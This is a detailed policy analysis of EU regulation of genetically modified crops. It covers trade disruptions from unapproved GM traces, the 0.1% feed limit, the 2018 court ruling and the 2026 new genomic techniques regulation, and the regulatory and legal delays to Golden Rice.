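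Fairer rules would require a government to give reasons for banning a crop even when the company does not object, because farmers bear the cost. The rules would also offer something to countries that want to grow these crops. A country can now refuse a crop that the EU has approved but cannot allow one on which the EU has failed to decide. Spain's authority found no evidence of risk in maize 1507 in 2003, but Spanish farmers still may not plant it.

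## Unapproved traces in imports and disrupted trade

Farmers in the EU cannot plant a new GM seed until the EU approves it, but farmers in Iowa need only American approval, and some of their harvest goes to Europe as animal feed. Asynchronous approval occurs when an exporting country has approved a GM event and an importing country has not yet done so. It disrupts trade because of zero tolerance, the rule that a shipment with any detectable trace of an unapproved event may not be sold. Between 2005 and 2009, such traces held up European imports of maize feed, rice, flax and soya, and economists warned that the EU could run short of animal feed.

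### How a trace stops a cargo

American farmers deliver their maize to grain elevators, which store the harvests of many farms together. Trains and ships then carry it to Europe, and the same silos and holds may take soybeans next. Some maize dust stays behind and mixes with the soybeans. Voosen's *Trade Chaos Looms as GM Crops Proliferate*, a 2009 article for the news service Greenwire, quotes an EU researcher as saying, "The boats are not fully cleaned."

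Officials test for unapproved events only at the port of arrival, when the seller can no longer cancel the shipment and sending it elsewhere is expensive. The owner of the cargo may have to pay for the ship to wait, sell the grain cheaply in another country or even destroy it. *The global pipeline of new GM crops*, a 2009 study by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's research service, calls this the "destination risk". Some exporters therefore charge more for risky destinations or prefer buyers in countries that cause fewer problems.

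According to Voosen, most countries, including the United States, also apply zero tolerance, though the US seldom had to enforce it while most new GM crops came from American companies.

### The incidents of 2005 to 2009

The early European cases involved crops that the exporting country had not approved either. Traces of Bt10, an insect-resistant maize, turned up in American shipments in 2005, and LL601 rice followed in 2006. The EU responded by requiring test certificates and sometimes by having cargoes tested both before shipment and on arrival. Faster EU approval would not have prevented these cases, because the crops had entered the food chain by accident.

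American farmers began growing the maize DAS-59122, sold as Herculex, commercially in 2006, but the EU did not approve it until October 2007. Traces appeared in corn gluten feed, a by-product of starch-making that European farmers feed to their animals. *The Impact of Asynchronous Approvals for Biotech Crops* (Kalaitzandonakes, Giddings and colleagues, 2016), a survey of research paid for by the US Department of Agriculture, reports that American shipments of this feed to the EU fell from 200,000–250,000 tonnes a month to almost nothing for much of the next two years. It cites an estimate that this cost European livestock farmers as much as €1.6 billion.

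That figure is an upper estimate. The European Commission's *Economic Impact of Unapproved GMOs on EU Feed Imports and Livestock Production* (2007) predicted much less damage because farmers could switch to other feeds, although the costs could be substantial in countries such as Spain, Portugal and Ireland. Moving maize from Hungary to Spain, for example, cost about €60 a tonne. The trade had also been shrinking, from 4.8 million tonnes in 2000 to 2.5 million in 2006. The report correctly predicted that approving DAS-59122 would not bring the trade back, because seed companies were launching other new events in the United States before the EU had cleared them. By 2016 only Ireland's imports had returned to their earlier level.

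In 2009 traces of Triffid, a GM flax that Canada and the United States had approved, turned up in European bakery products. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues put the cost at C$30 million for Canadian growers and €39 million for European food producers and consumers. Years later, Canada was still exporting less than half as much flax as before. The tests may have been wrong, because there was no specific marker for Triffid and the levels found were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

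The soya cases of the same year caused the most alarm. From the summer of 2009, officials in Spain, Germany and Denmark stopped at least a dozen American cargoes of soybeans or soya meal, more than 200,000 tonnes in all, because they contained dust from unapproved maize. Most of the traces were below 0.1%. *Three speedy GM maize approvals ease soy imports* (Halliday, 2009) cites a projection from Wageningen University in the Netherlands that losing American soya until March 2010 would cost €3.5–5 billion.

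The dispute ended quickly. In late October, ten days after the Council failed to reach a decision, the Commission approved three of the four maize varieties that were holding up the soya. The Commission can evidently act within days of an inconclusive vote when livestock farmers need the product.

### The 0.1% limit for feed

The soya dispute led to *Commission Regulation (EU) No 619/2011*, which sets a limit of 0.1% by mass for certain unapproved events in animal feed. The European Commission calls this a "technical zero" because it is the lowest level at which official laboratories can reliably reproduce each other's results. Officially, zero tolerance still applies and the regulation only standardises the testing, but in practice feed with a smaller trace may be sold.

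Suppose a ship brings 60,000 tonnes of soybeans that contain traces of an unapproved soybean. At the 0.1% limit, the shipment would contain 60 tonnes of the unapproved soybean, or about 300 million beans. Inspectors must collect a sample of at least 35,000 beans (about 7 kg) and send at least 10,000 of them to the laboratory. About ten of those 10,000 would be unapproved if the shipment were at the limit.

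The laboratory also subtracts its margin of error before comparing the result with the limit. If it measures 0.13% with a margin of 0.04 percentage points, the result counts as 0.09% and the cargo passes, although it probably contains about 78 tonnes of the unapproved soybean. A result of 0.15% would count as 0.11% and fail. The limit applies to each event separately, so a cargo can pass with several events just below it.

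Without such a limit, test results depend a lot on luck. If the same ship carried only 6 tonnes of the unapproved soybean, a sample of 10,000 beans would contain one unapproved bean on average. Even with perfect mixing and a perfect test, about 37% of such samples would contain none. This helps explain why, according to Voosen, it was not uncommon for a shipment to test negative in an American port and positive in Germany.

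The limit covers events that another country has approved and for which an EU application has been pending for more than three months, provided that EFSA has not identified a risk at that level and laboratories have a validated test and reference material. It also covers older events whose EU permits have expired. Zero tolerance still applies to crops whose developers never apply in Europe and to crops that no country has approved, such as Bt10 in 2005.

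The tolerance for food also remains zero. The Commission justified this by pointing out that most imports likely to contain GMOs go into feed, but the distinction is awkward because processors make cooking oil and animal feed from the same soybeans. A limit for both food and feed would be more practical. Any allowance lets people eat a product before the EU has finished assessing it and gives exporters less reason to keep crops apart, but these concerns seem modest at less than one part in a thousand, with EFSA able to exclude an event it considers risky.

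The Standing Committee gave this measure a favourable opinion, although it has never produced a majority for authorising a GM crop under the 2003 regulation. Governments were apparently willing to agree on rules for GM feed when those rules concerned laboratory methods.

### Forecasts of a feed shortage

Economists worried far more about soya than about maize. The EU imported about 34 million tonnes of soybeans and soya meal in 2006, measured as meal, and the Commission's 2007 study estimated that other protein crops could replace at most 10–20% of that. The study examined a scenario in which American farmers started growing MON 89788, a new herbicide-tolerant soybean, before the EU approved it, and imports stopped for all of 2009 and 2010.

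If only American soya imports stopped, the economists expected little effect, since Brazil and Argentina could fill the gap. If Argentina's stopped too, Brazil could make up part of the loss. The worst case assumed that imports from all three countries stopped and no other supplier replaced them. The economists warned that this went beyond what their model could handle, and it produced implausibly large increases in feed spending of 2,068% in the first year and 683% in the second.

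Henseler and colleagues (2013) ran a similar simulation in *On the asynchronous approvals of GM crops*, also assuming that all three countries stopped selling soya to the EU. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues summarise that simulation and three others, by Kalaitzandonakes, Kaufman and Miller (2014), Nowicki and colleagues (2010) and Philippidis (2010), who looked at Spain.

| Study | Assumption | Projected effect |
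|---|---|---|
| European Commission | US and Argentine soya stops for two years, Brazil sells more | Feed spending up 23%, pork output down 2% and poultry down 3% in the second year |
| European Commission | US, Argentine and Brazilian soya stops for two years, no replacement | Feed spending up more than 600%, pork output down 35% and poultry down 44% in the second year |
| Kalaitzandonakes, Kaufman and Miller | Soya from all three stops | Soya prices roughly triple |
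| Henseler and colleagues | Soya from all three stops | Net soybean imports down by more than a third, prices up 30% |
| Nowicki and colleagues | All suppliers lost, substitutes readily available | Meat output down 3–5% |
| Philippidis | EU trade disruption over unapproved GM crops | Spanish pork and poultry output down by up to 35%, consumer prices up by as much as 56% |

Several of these studies model a halt in sales from the three countries, yet the projected price rise ranges from 30% to about 200%. Most of the difference probably comes from how easily buyers can find other supplies in each model. The studies are therefore better evidence of Europe's dependence on imported protein than of the likely cost of zero tolerance.

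Dutch researchers examined smaller disruptions. Poultry World's *US soybean ban costs NL poultry sector millions* reports an estimate, commissioned by two industry organisations, that losing American soya would cost the Dutch feed and food sector €91–208 million and raise pig and poultry feed prices by 3–11%. *Impact of Unapproved Genetically Modified Soybean on the EU Feed Industry*, by Aramyan, van Wagenberg and Backus, models what zero tolerance would cost feed makers. The results depend heavily on how much unapproved soya gets into approved cargoes, which the team had to estimate using expert judgement.

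The JRC counted the GM crops that companies and public institutes were developing and predicted that the number of events in commercial use worldwide would rise from about 30 to more than 120 by 2015. It expected about half to come from Asia and Latin America, where developers working for local markets might never apply for EU approval. More incidents of unapproved traces in imports therefore seemed almost inevitable.

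### Why the shortages did not come

The forecast shortages did not occur. The Commission approved MON 89788 at the end of 2008, before the assumed two-year interruption could begin. According to Eurostat, EU imports of soybeans and soya meal each fell by about a tenth in 2009, a recession year. The worst-case forecast was that imports of oilseed meals would fall by about three-quarters. The cargoes stopped in 2009 amounted to less than 1% of annual soya imports.

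Industry had also overstated its needs. The *Food and feed chain dossier* (2009), which trade groups circulated that July, said European processors would need about 7.5 million tonnes of American soybeans between mid-September and March. The EU imported only 3.6 million tonnes from the United States in all of 2008 and about 2.2 million in 2009.

The number of new crops also grew more slowly than the JRC had expected. By 2016, new events in the major crops had fallen well behind projections, according to Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues. In *The global pipeline of GM crops out to 2020* (2016), Parisi, Tillie and Rodríguez-Cerezo expected a few field crops and farming traits to continue to dominate the market.

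The forecasts were not necessarily bad, since they described what would happen if nobody reacted. Agriculture commissioner Mariann Fischer Boel used the prospect of a feed crisis to press for faster approvals, and Argentina and Brazil had their own reasons to avoid one. But some advocates have since presented the simulated results as real events. The 2007 study projected a 22.8% rise in feed spending under its middle scenario. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues reported this as a rise in prices. One of them then wrote *The Price of Folly*, an essay for the Washington think tank ITIF, which lists price rises of 23% to more than 600% as the result of an actual disruption to European soya imports.

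### Effects on trade that did happen

Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues describe a study of actual trade flows by de Faria and Wieck (2015), which found that pairs of countries with larger gaps between their approvals traded less cotton, maize and soybeans. This fits what happened to corn gluten feed, but low trade could also partly cause the gaps. A seed company has little reason to hurry an application in a country that buys little of the crop, and a government that imports little has little reason to hurry its review.

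Incidents have been common. In a 2013 survey by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, 35% of responding countries had found low levels of unapproved GM crops in shipments, and most incidents disrupted trade. The number of incidents is a poor guide to their total cost, since many cargoes went to another buyer.

### Holding back seed until importers approve

The large seed companies now try to prevent such incidents by keeping a new seed off the market until all major importers of the crop have approved it. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues think the policy has had at least some success. Under this policy, American farmers may have to wait for officials in Brussels or Beijing to approve a seed that American regulators have already cleared.

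An importer's influence depends on how much it buys. In 2007, according to the European Commission, the EU took 9% of American exports of soybeans and soya meal, 42% of Argentina's and 51% of Brazil's. The United States approved new crops without waiting for Europe. Argentina formally considered the effect on exports in its approval procedure and had not released new GM crops before the EU approved them. The Commission expected the EU's influence to weaken as China bought more South American soya.

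Companies also have legal reasons to wait. In a trade law journal, Phillipson and Smyth examine the possible liability of developers, farmers, shippers and others when a crop goes on sale before importers have approved it. American farmers were growing Syngenta's insect-resistant maize MIR162 before China had approved it for import, and in 2014 Chinese authorities turned away more than 1.25 million tonnes of American maize and distillers' grains, a by-product of ethanol production. American growers and grain traders sued Syngenta.

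Holding back seed prevents these losses but causes others that are harder to see. In one simulation, a three-year delay to new herbicide-tolerant soybeans would cost producers and consumers worldwide $20 billion over ten years. Kalaitzandonakes led both that study and the survey that cites it. The figure depends on how much farmers would gain from the new seeds, so the size of the loss is much more doubtful than its existence.

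The policy also means that the EU's inconclusive votes can affect farmers outside Europe. If a vote against an import permit adds months to the procedure, and the EU is the last major importer to decide, those farmers wait longer for the seed.

### China's approvals and the position in 2026

China delays exporters by accepting a developer's application only after the crop's home country has approved it for the same use. According to ITIF, China also requires field trials and animal feeding studies on its own territory, even for crops it will only import.

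Jin, Drabik and colleagues (2019), in *Getting an Imported GM Crop Approved in China*, studied 50 GM varieties that China approved for import between 2002 and 2017. Approval took 34 months on average, ranging from 18 months for one maize variety to 71 for MIR162, and took 15 to 16 months longer after 2010. These averages are approximate because exact application dates were available for only half the varieties. China approved varieties 4.2 years after the United States on average, but it approved the 32 varieties also approved by the EU about a year before the EU did. They attribute part of the EU's lag behind China to its highly political risk management stage.

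That comparison ends in 2017. The EU has since handled at least one import faster, the soybean MON 94637, which took about 28 months, less than China's earlier average. Eurofins' *Authorisation Status of Genetically Modified Plants in the European Community* (2025) still lists the 0.1% limit for unapproved traces in feed, subject to conditions, fourteen years after the Commission introduced it.

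## The 2018 court ruling on gene editing and the 2026 exemption

Whether a plant must go through the EU's approval system depends on how its breeder changed its DNA, not on the traits of the finished plant. The distinction hardly matters for transgenic crops, because a bacterial gene in a maize plant is both a new feature and a clear sign of how it got there. It matters more for gene editing, because the finished plant may not show how its DNA was changed. CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, cuts DNA at a chosen spot, and the cell often loses or alters a few letters of DNA as it repairs the cut. The same small change can arise by chance in a field, or after a breeder has irradiated the seed.

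In 2023 the EU's own network of GMO laboratories reported that no test can tell a gene-edited plant from a conventionally bred one if their DNA is identical. Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist, photographed his gene-edited cabbage before and after the EU's Court of Justice changed its legal status in a 2018 ruling on gene editing. "It's still the same plant," he told the journal *Nature*, in remarks reprinted by the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2018).

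### What the Court decided

Case C-528/16 began in France, where Confédération paysanne, a union of small farmers, and eight other associations challenged rules that exempted plants made by mutagenesis from GMO law. Mutagenesis changes an organism's own DNA without adding any from another species. Directive 2001/18 exempts it, but lawmakers wrote the exemption when breeders mostly used radiation or chemicals. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, asked the Court of Justice whether the exemption also covered newer methods.

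On 25 July 2018 the Court ruled that the directive's exemption for mutagenesis does not cover newer gene-editing methods. According to its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-528/16 Confédération paysanne and Others* (2018), all organisms made by mutagenesis are GMOs, and only techniques with conventional uses and a long safety record are exempt from the directive's obligations. Member states may regulate even those techniques. The Court reasoned that the newer methods could carry risks similar to those of transgenesis, and small farmers' groups quoted this reasoning when they celebrated the ruling. Reuters' *Top EU court* (2018) reported that the biotech industry had argued that much gene editing differs little from natural or radiation-induced mutation.

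The judgment seems a sound interpretation of the 2001 directive. Lawmakers had exempted mutagenesis because of its safety record, and CRISPR had no comparable one. The problem is the directive itself, which lets a breeder use radiation to cause random mutations in seeds and sell the result without a GMO permit, but requires a full dossier for one deliberate change.

The ruling was also hard to enforce. Every application must include a detection method, but one may not exist for a mutation that also occurs in nature. If an exporter shipped an edited crop without declaring it, officials testing the cargo might not detect the edit.

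### Eight years to a new law

In November 2019 the governments asked the Commission to study the legal status of new genomic techniques (NGTs), the EU's term for gene editing and related methods. The study, published in April 2021, concluded that GMO law was not fit for plants made by some of these techniques. On 5 July 2023 the Commission proposed to treat many of these plants as conventional.

Parliament settled its position in April 2024 and demanded a ban on patents for NGT plants. The Council was deadlocked. Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026) attributes this mainly to disagreement over patents, but also to disagreement over labelling, which some governments wanted on everything made from the plants. Negotiators from the three institutions nevertheless began talks in spring 2025 and reached a compromise on 3 December. It allowed patents and required labels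 only on seed. It also kept herbicide-tolerant and insecticide-producing plants out of the exemption, as Parliament had requested.

National ambassadors confirmed a majority on 19 December, and ministers adopted the text on 21 April 2026 without discussion. Parliament approved it unamended on 17 June. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and applies from 17 July 2028. Until then, according to the European Commission, the GMO rules still apply to every edited plant.

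### Which plants escape the GMO rules

The regulation, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), covers cisgenesis and targeted mutagenesis, which alters DNA at a chosen place. The final plant must not contain any foreign DNA the breeder used to make it, such as the gene for the CRISPR cutting enzyme. Transgenic plants and all edited animals and microorganisms stay under the old law.

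Plants that meet numerical criteria belong to category 1 and count as equivalent to conventional ones:

- After targeted mutagenesis, each substitution or insertion may involve at most 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, while a deletion may be of any length. A protein-coding sequence may contain at most three changes, but changes in introns and regulatory sequences do not count towards the three.
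- After cisgenesis, the inserted DNA must be a continuous sequence that already exists in the gene pool available to breeders. The result must match a combination found in that pool or leave the plant's own genes uninterrupted. Breeders may also flip or move stretches of the plant's own DNA on the same conditions.
- The total may not exceed 20 changes per monoploid genome, meaning one basic set of chromosomes. A potato with four sets may therefore carry twice as many changes as a maize plant with two.

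A plant that meets all of this still falls into category 2 if the breeder intended it to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticidal substance.

The regulation only partly makes the shift described in Parliament's press release, reprinted in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, from regulating plants by how they were made to regulating them by their genetic makeup. A breeder needs a GMO permit for a herbicide-tolerant plant made with CRISPR, but not for an identical plant made with radiation. Yet according to the regulation itself, herbicide tolerance can lead to resistant weeds whatever the breeding technique. If the worry is about weeds, a rule for all herbicide-tolerant crops would make more sense.

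Hungary objected to the criteria from the other side, calling the scheme conceptually flawed in a statement in the Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2026) because it sorts plants by the type, size and number of changes and ignores their new traits and the risks these might bring. Austria added that nobody had properly explained why the limits correspond to conventional breeding. They have a point, since an insertion of 21 nucleotides is not obviously more dangerous than one of 20. But regulators need limits that a laboratory can check, and judging traits case by case would bring back much of the old procedure.

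### How a plant gets its status

Before running field trials, a developer asks a national authority to confirm that the plant is in category 1. The authority has 30 working days to report, and the Commission and other governments then have 20 days to object. If nobody does, the authority decides within another 10 working days, so the whole process takes about eleven weeks. If someone objects, the Commission consults EFSA and decides. A developer who skips European trials applies to EFSA, which has 30 working days to give its view, and the Commission then has another 30 working days to prepare a decision. By comparison, Bayer's genetically modified soybean MON 94637 took 860 days to get an import permit.

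The voting procedure also differs. The Commission decides on category 1 status under the "advisory procedure", in which a committee of member states gives an opinion that the Commission must take into account but need not follow, so an inconclusive vote cannot hold up the decision. The regulation justifies this on the grounds that the check is technical and involves no judgement about risk. Offspring of a category 1 plant need no new check if breeders produce them by ordinary crossing, unlike stacks of GM events.

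| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GMO safety assessment | No | Yes, adapted to the plant |
| Votes that can deadlock | No | Yes |
| Label on seed | "NGT-1" and an identification number | GMO label |
| Label on food | No | GMO label |
| National ban on growing it | Not available | Available |
| Use in organic farming | Forbidden | Forbidden |

For category 2 plants, applicants must supply toxicity and allergy data only where these help to test a specific risk. Rat-feeding studies may therefore no longer be required in every case, though the Commission has yet to write the detailed rules. EFSA aims to finish its assessment in six months, or four for plants with useful traits such as drought tolerance, and a permit normally becomes permanent at its first renewal. But authorisation still goes through the committees that have never produced a majority for a GM crop. Developers will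 have a strong incentive to design plants that stay within category 1.

### Why governments reached a majority this time

Eighteen of the 27 governments voted for the regulation in April 2026. They represented 66.59% of the EU's population, barely above the required 65%. Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained.

Many of the supporters had long opposed GM crops. All five governments that announced the 1999 halt in approvals voted yes, as did eleven of those that opted out of growing GM crops in 2015. Their support did not extend to GM crops in general. Six days after the vote, the Standing Committee again failed to reach an opinion on the maize NK603 × T25. Parliament also objected to renewing approval of a GM soybean three weeks after it approved the NGT law.

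One explanation is that ministers had to decide only once, on a general rule. A government risks little by voting against a single soybean, but here nobody else could act if the governments failed to agree, so those that wanted reform had to vote for it. This helps explain why a majority was possible but not the timing, because the same kind of vote had been available since 2023 and the Council had been deadlocked for most of that time.

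Arguments about farming and climate also mattered, though probably less than supporters think. The regulation's preamble mentions climate change, plant disease, pesticide targets and food security. Copa and Cogeca, the main European farm lobby, called the law a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*, and ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) describes a coalition of 30 farm and food organisations that supported it. But Austria and Hungary voted no even though they accepted that the techniques, or the innovation behind them, could be valuable. Supporters could also have made the same arguments throughout the years of deadlock.

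The exclusions probably did more to make the law acceptable. Most GM crops that governments have fought over are herbicide-tolerant or insect-resistant, and the regulation exempts neither trait. A minister could support disease-resistant potatoes without supporting Bayer's soybeans. Alexander Bernhuber, an Austrian conservative in the European Parliament, stressed in a party press release that older genetic engineering would remain banned in Austria (APA-OTS, *Bernhuber pocht auf praxistaugliche Umsetzung bei neuen Züchtungsmethoden*, 2026).

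The last step was France's change of position. In 2018 the French government had welcomed the Court's ruling as protection for consumers and the environment, according to Agence Europe's *French government welcomes European Court of Justice's clarification*. Inf'OGM reports that France dropped its long-standing position in December 2025, after the Commission promised to uphold the compromise, including its measures on patents. France has about 15% of the EU's population, so without its vote the supporters would have represented only about 51%. Spain, Italy or Poland could also have blocked the law by abstaining, but France is the one known to have changed position.

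GMWatch's *Review 606* links the biotech industry's recent gains to Brexit and the rise of the far right. The link to the far right fits the EU record poorly, because most members of the groups to the right of the European People's Party vote against GM imports in the European Parliament.

### Objections and replies

Environmental groups object most to the loss of safety assessment. GMWatch warns that category 1 plants will reach fields without a safety check and that companies will no longer be liable for harm. Austria argued that this breaches the precautionary principle and the Cartagena Protocol, and Slovenia pointed to unintended genetic changes. The claim about liability is overstated, since general rules on environmental liability, seeds and food safety still apply, including emergency measures against dangerous products. Foods whose composition has changed significantly must also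 be assessed as novel foods.

Slovenia's concern is real, but it applies at least as much to radiation breeding, which produces many unplanned mutations and requires no assessment. Critics can fairly reply that editing lets breeders combine many deliberate changes much faster than before. That would be a reason to watch the first products closely, and the regulation requires the Commission to monitor their effects.

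Consumer groups and more than 350 food companies asked for labels on the final food. Supporters of the exemption reply that seed labels and a public database let any supply chain avoid the plants, and that no test could check a food label anyway. The second argument is weak, because a laboratory can't tell how a carrot was grown either, and organic labels rely on records and inspections instead. Food labels were possible, though they would have cost money and might have scared off buyers.

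Organic farmers are not allowed to use NGT plants, but a miller or feed dealer further down the chain will see no label identifying the plants. Austria asked how organic farmers could comply without large extra costs. The regulation protects them from punishment for accidental or technically unavoidable traces, but not from the cost of separate supply chains. Croatia and Hungary also wanted every country to be able to ban cultivation, as it can with older GM crops. The Cypriot and Hungarian parliaments formally objected that the law took too much power from member states.

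The complaint about patents is harder to answer. BIO AUSTRIA, the Austrian organic farmers' association, said in APA-OTS's *Nach EU-Beschluss zu Neuer Gentechnik* (2026) that patents endanger farmers and breeders. Patents cannot cover traits that occur in nature, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026), and a patent on an edited plant does not extend to plants bred by crossing. But if an edited plant and a crossed one are genetically identical, a small breeder may struggle to prove where a trait came from.

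The regulation deals with patents mostly through disclosure. Applicants must list the patents they know of, and patent holders who apply must state whether they will license on fair terms. Nobody verifies these declarations, and the planned code of conduct is voluntary. The Commission must assess the effects one year after the first products reach the market, in mid-2029 at the earliest. If it finds serious barriers, it must propose binding rules where appropriate.

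## Golden Rice and what delayed it

Critics who argue that resistance to GMOs has caused deaths in poor countries most often cite Golden Rice. The rice makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its inventors had a prototype in 1999, but Filipino farmers did not grow it commercially until 2022, and a court stopped them in 2024. Nobody ever sought an EU permit to grow it, so the deadlocked votes in Brussels did not hold it up, and any European contribution to the delay was indirect.

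### A rice that makes beta-carotene

Vitamin A deficiency damages the eyes and weakens the immune system, so children who have it are more likely to die of infections such as measles. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates that more than 125 million children under five are affected. Each year 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind from it, and more than half of them die within a year. *Golden opportunities*, a study of consumers in Bangladesh and the Philippines, attributes about 2% of deaths among under-fives worldwide to the deficiency.

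Rice plants make beta-carotene in their leaves but not in the part of the grain that people eat. According to *Biofortification*, a review of nutrient-enriched crops, no known variety has it there, so breeders could not introduce it by crossing. Ingo Potrykus in Zurich and Peter Beyer in Freiburg got the grain to make beta-carotene by adding two genes, one from a daffodil and one from a soil bacterium. In 2005 researchers at Syngenta reported a second version, with a maize gene in place of the daffodil gene. It contained up to 23 times as much carotenoid, the family of pigments that includes beta-carotene, as the first.

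This increase addressed one of the opponents' main objections. Greenpeace claimed in 2005 that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kg of the rice a day to get enough vitamin A. According to Wesseler and Zilberman, versions of the rice contain between 1.6 and 35 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. If Greenpeace's figure was roughly right for the version with the least beta-carotene, the same child would need about 140 grams a day of the version with the most, and less if other foods supplied some of the vitamin.

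A cup of cooked rice of the variety approved in the Philippines provides 30–50% of the average vitamin A requirement for children under five and for pregnant or breastfeeding women, according to *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines*, a 2026 article. The body needs some fat in the meal to absorb the beta-carotene. Opponents cite an Indian study which found that the beta-carotene breaks down quickly in storage, which would reduce the benefit for families who keep their rice for months.

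### From prototype to permit

In 2000 the inventors partnered with Syngenta, which had experience preparing safety dossiers. Farmers earning less than $10,000 a year from the rice pay no royalties. Wesseler and Zilberman say that patents did not delay the project, and that experts expected the first varieties by 2002.

Breeders then had to move the trait into varieties that farmers already liked. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), based in the Philippines, first concentrated on the event GR2R. In 2014 it reported that the rice had yielded less in trials than comparable local varieties, and it later switched to another event, GR2E. In February 2017 the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) applied to run field trials of GR2E, and it applied jointly with IRRI for approval to use the rice as food.

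Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States cleared Golden Rice as food in 2018. IRRI (2018) quotes the Australian and New Zealand finding that it is as safe to eat as conventional rice. None of these countries planned to grow it. According to The Daily Observer, a Bangladeshi newspaper, the clearances were meant to prevent problems if the rice accidentally turned up in food supplies.

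The Philippines permitted field trials of Golden Rice in May 2019 and commercial growing in July 2021, becoming the first country to approve the crop for farmers. Growing began in October 2022, and 17 sites produced more than 100 tons in the first three months, according to The Business Standard's *Despite opposition, GMO may be the way forward*.

Bangladesh has taken longer to decide. Its rice institute applied on 26 November 2017, and the environment ministry was still reviewing the application in 2021, according to The Daily Star's *Philippines' approval of Vitamin-A enriched 'Golden Rice' a positive for Bangladesh too*. The agriculture minister has since promised to help the application along, but Bangladesh does not appear to have approved the rice by late 2026. Bangladeshi farmers have grown a GM insect-resistant eggplant since 2014, so the government does not reject all GM food crops.

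### The Philippine court cases

The lawsuits began with another crop, an insect-resistant eggplant. In 2012 Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a Filipino network of farmers and scientists, sued to stop its field trials. The Philippine Supreme Court ruled for them in December 2015, striking down the country's 2002 rules on GM crops and freezing all new GMO applications until the government replaced the rules. Five government departments then issued new ones, and in July 2016 the court withdrew its ruling because the trials had already ended. This history comes from the Philippine Court of Appeals' decision in the later Golden Rice case (2024). The freeze can have delayed Golden Rice only by months, and it is not clear that PhilRice was ready to apply during it.

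On 17 October 2022, just as farmers began growing the rice, Greenpeace, MASIPAG and others asked the Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The Supreme Court issued the writ in April 2023 and sent the case to the Court of Appeals to hear the evidence. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit and ordered PhilRice to stop all commercial growing. The order also covered the eggplant. Bautista reports in *CA stops GMO production* that the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects. According to Rappler, a Philippine news site, the halt lasts until the government agencies submit proof of safety and of compliance with all legal requirements.

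No crop, including the conventional rice Filipinos already eat, could meet a demand for full certainty. The opponents had a better argument about procedure. They had asked for a formal hearing in 2017, and Greenpeace said the plant bureau never heard its objections. But a court could have ordered a hearing without requiring a level of proof that no regulator can supply.

PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The court does not appear to have ruled since. Government projects to distribute Golden Rice have stopped. Farmers still grow other GM crops, and GM maize covered 741,000 hectares in early 2025. In April 2026 regulators approved commercial growing of a different GM rice, high in iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of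 Food and Law II* (2026).

### Was regulation to blame, or was the rice not ready?

Potrykus argued in 2010 that regulation prevents the development of GM crops meant for the public good. In his view, rules that treat genetic engineering as uniquely risky kept Golden Rice, a finished invention, from the people who needed it. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover disputed this in 2016, saying that the rice had done poorly in Philippine test plots, its developers had not yet applied for approval to grow it commercially, and activists were not the main cause of the delay.

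The dates support Stone and Glover up to 2017. The second version did not exist until 2005, so the rice that might have reached farmers in 2002 would have been the weak first version. For the next twelve years, the main task was to produce a variety that farmers would want to plant. Protesters destroyed a Philippine trial plot in 2013, but it was one of several, and the yield problem would have remained without the attack.

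Regulation can also slow a crop before anyone applies for a permit. In *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) answer Stone by pointing to the rule that each event needs its own approval. Because a dossier for every event would cost too much, developers pick one early and cross it into local varieties over many generations. If they pick badly, they lose years, as IRRI did with GR2R. Under lighter rules, they could have inserted the genes into many varieties at once and kept the best results. This convincingly explains why the work took so long, but it does not show how many years a cheaper system would have saved, and breeders would still have needed to fix the yields.

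| Period | Stage | Main cause of the time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2005 | From the first version to the second | Laboratory work |
| 2005–2017 | Breeding and trials before the GR2E application | Breeding and low yields, probably made worse by event-by-event rules |
| 2017–2021 | Philippine review | National regulation, with objections from campaigners |
| 2021–2024 | Registration, seed production and first harvests | Ordinary rollout |
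| 2024–2026 | Halt to growing | Litigation by campaigners |

Activists' clearest effect on Golden Rice is therefore recent. The Philippine review took almost four and a half years, including field trials that any new variety would need in some form. ISAAA reports that Philippine officials now aim to complete each standard evaluation in 35 to 40 working days, which suggests that some of the earlier review time was avoidable. Bangladesh is a better example of regulatory delay, because its breeders had submitted an application and no court had blocked it.

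### How many healthy years did India lose?

Researchers estimate the harm from the delay in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Stein, Sachdev and Qaim (2006), in *Can genetic engineering for the poor pay off?*, estimated that Golden Rice would cut India's burden from vitamin A deficiency by 8.8% if people ate it infrequently and it contained less beta-carotene. They put the cost at $3.06 to $19.40 per DALY saved, less than for vitamin supplements. The nutrition researcher Michael Krawinkel objected that their assumptions needed a firmer basis in biomedical research and that the rice could not replace established programmes. Stein, Sachdev and Qaim (2007) defended the analysis. Their earlier paper had recommended the rice only as an addition to other measures.

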